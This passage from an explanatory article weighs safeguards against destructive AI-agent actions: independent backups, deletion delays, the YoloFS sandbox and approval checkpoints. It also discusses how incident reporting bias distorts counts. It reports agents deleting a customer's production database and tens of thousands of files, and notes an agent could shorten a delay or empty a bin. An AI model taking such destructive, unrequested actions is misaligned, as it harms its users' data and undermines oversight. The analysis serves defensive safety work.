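Permissions can't prevent every loss, because some agents need to delete things. Backups help only if the same mistake can't destroy them too. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with the database, PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the deleted disk, and the September developer's project history was on the same computer as the files. Amazon and Railway restored the data in the first two cases from copies that the customers couldn't see and hadn't known about, but no team should count on such copies existing.

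Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program also builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can count the rows in a table. This is better than only knowing that a backup exists, because it shows that the backup works.

A delay before deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests sent by a program took effect immediately. After the PocketOS case, Railway applied the delay to those requests too.

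The earlier database table example, with an expected loss of $100 per deletion, shows how much a delay could be worth. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users noticed the harm immediately, users did so 83% of the time. If users noticed the same share of wrong deletions within 48 hours, and the owner could then recover everything, a delay would prevent $83 of the expected loss without using any reviewer's time. Human approval, worth $30 in that example, would prevent only another $5 once the delay is in place.

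The $83 is too high for a business like PocketOS, whose customers suffered while the data was missing. A delay also prevents permanent deletion only if the agent can't shorten it or empty the bin, and it doesn't help with a leaked password.

Zhong and colleagues built a similar safeguard for files, YoloFS. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the user can review what the commands did instead of guessing from their names. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents found and undid the damage themselves in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual, and users had fewer decisions to make. Something like this could have saved the 48,218 files, but not PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted that by sending a request to another company. YoloFS also can't undo reading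 a secret, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### Which incidents people report

All of these collections depend on somebody noticing a harm and choosing to publish it. A deleted database is easy to notice and likely to be written about, but a wrong invoice total may go unnoticed for months. A refused command usually leads to no report, and Kumar and colleagues warn that people seldom report controls that work. In 390 of their 487 records, the sources don't describe how any control performed.

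Counting only incidents can make a good checkpoint look useless. Suppose 1,000 harmful commands reach a checkpoint that stops 90% of them, while another 100 run with no checkpoint. Each group produces 100 incidents, even though the checkpoint stopped 900 harmful commands.

The bias can also make a checkpoint look more effective than it is. Among Kumar and colleagues' records of generative AI agents that took an action, 8% of those involving approval-gated agents describe real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous ones. This gap isn't good evidence that approvals prevent harm, because 23 of the 25 approval-gated records are security disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. The other two describe events in ordinary use, and both did harm. Kumar and colleagues say their counts can't measure how well a control works. They also disclose that their employer sells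 agent security products, which is a reason to treat any such vendor's totals as a way to find particular cases.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Incidents without an attacker in Wang and colleagues' pool rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more, and journalists had learned to look for these stories.

Companies could fill part of the gap by publishing what their checkpoints stop and how many of those blocks were correct. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. But in Anthropic's earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if every session consisted of 25 harmless actions, about 10% of sessions would still contain a block. Someone would have to examine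 a sample of the blocked actions to find out how much harm auto mode prevented.
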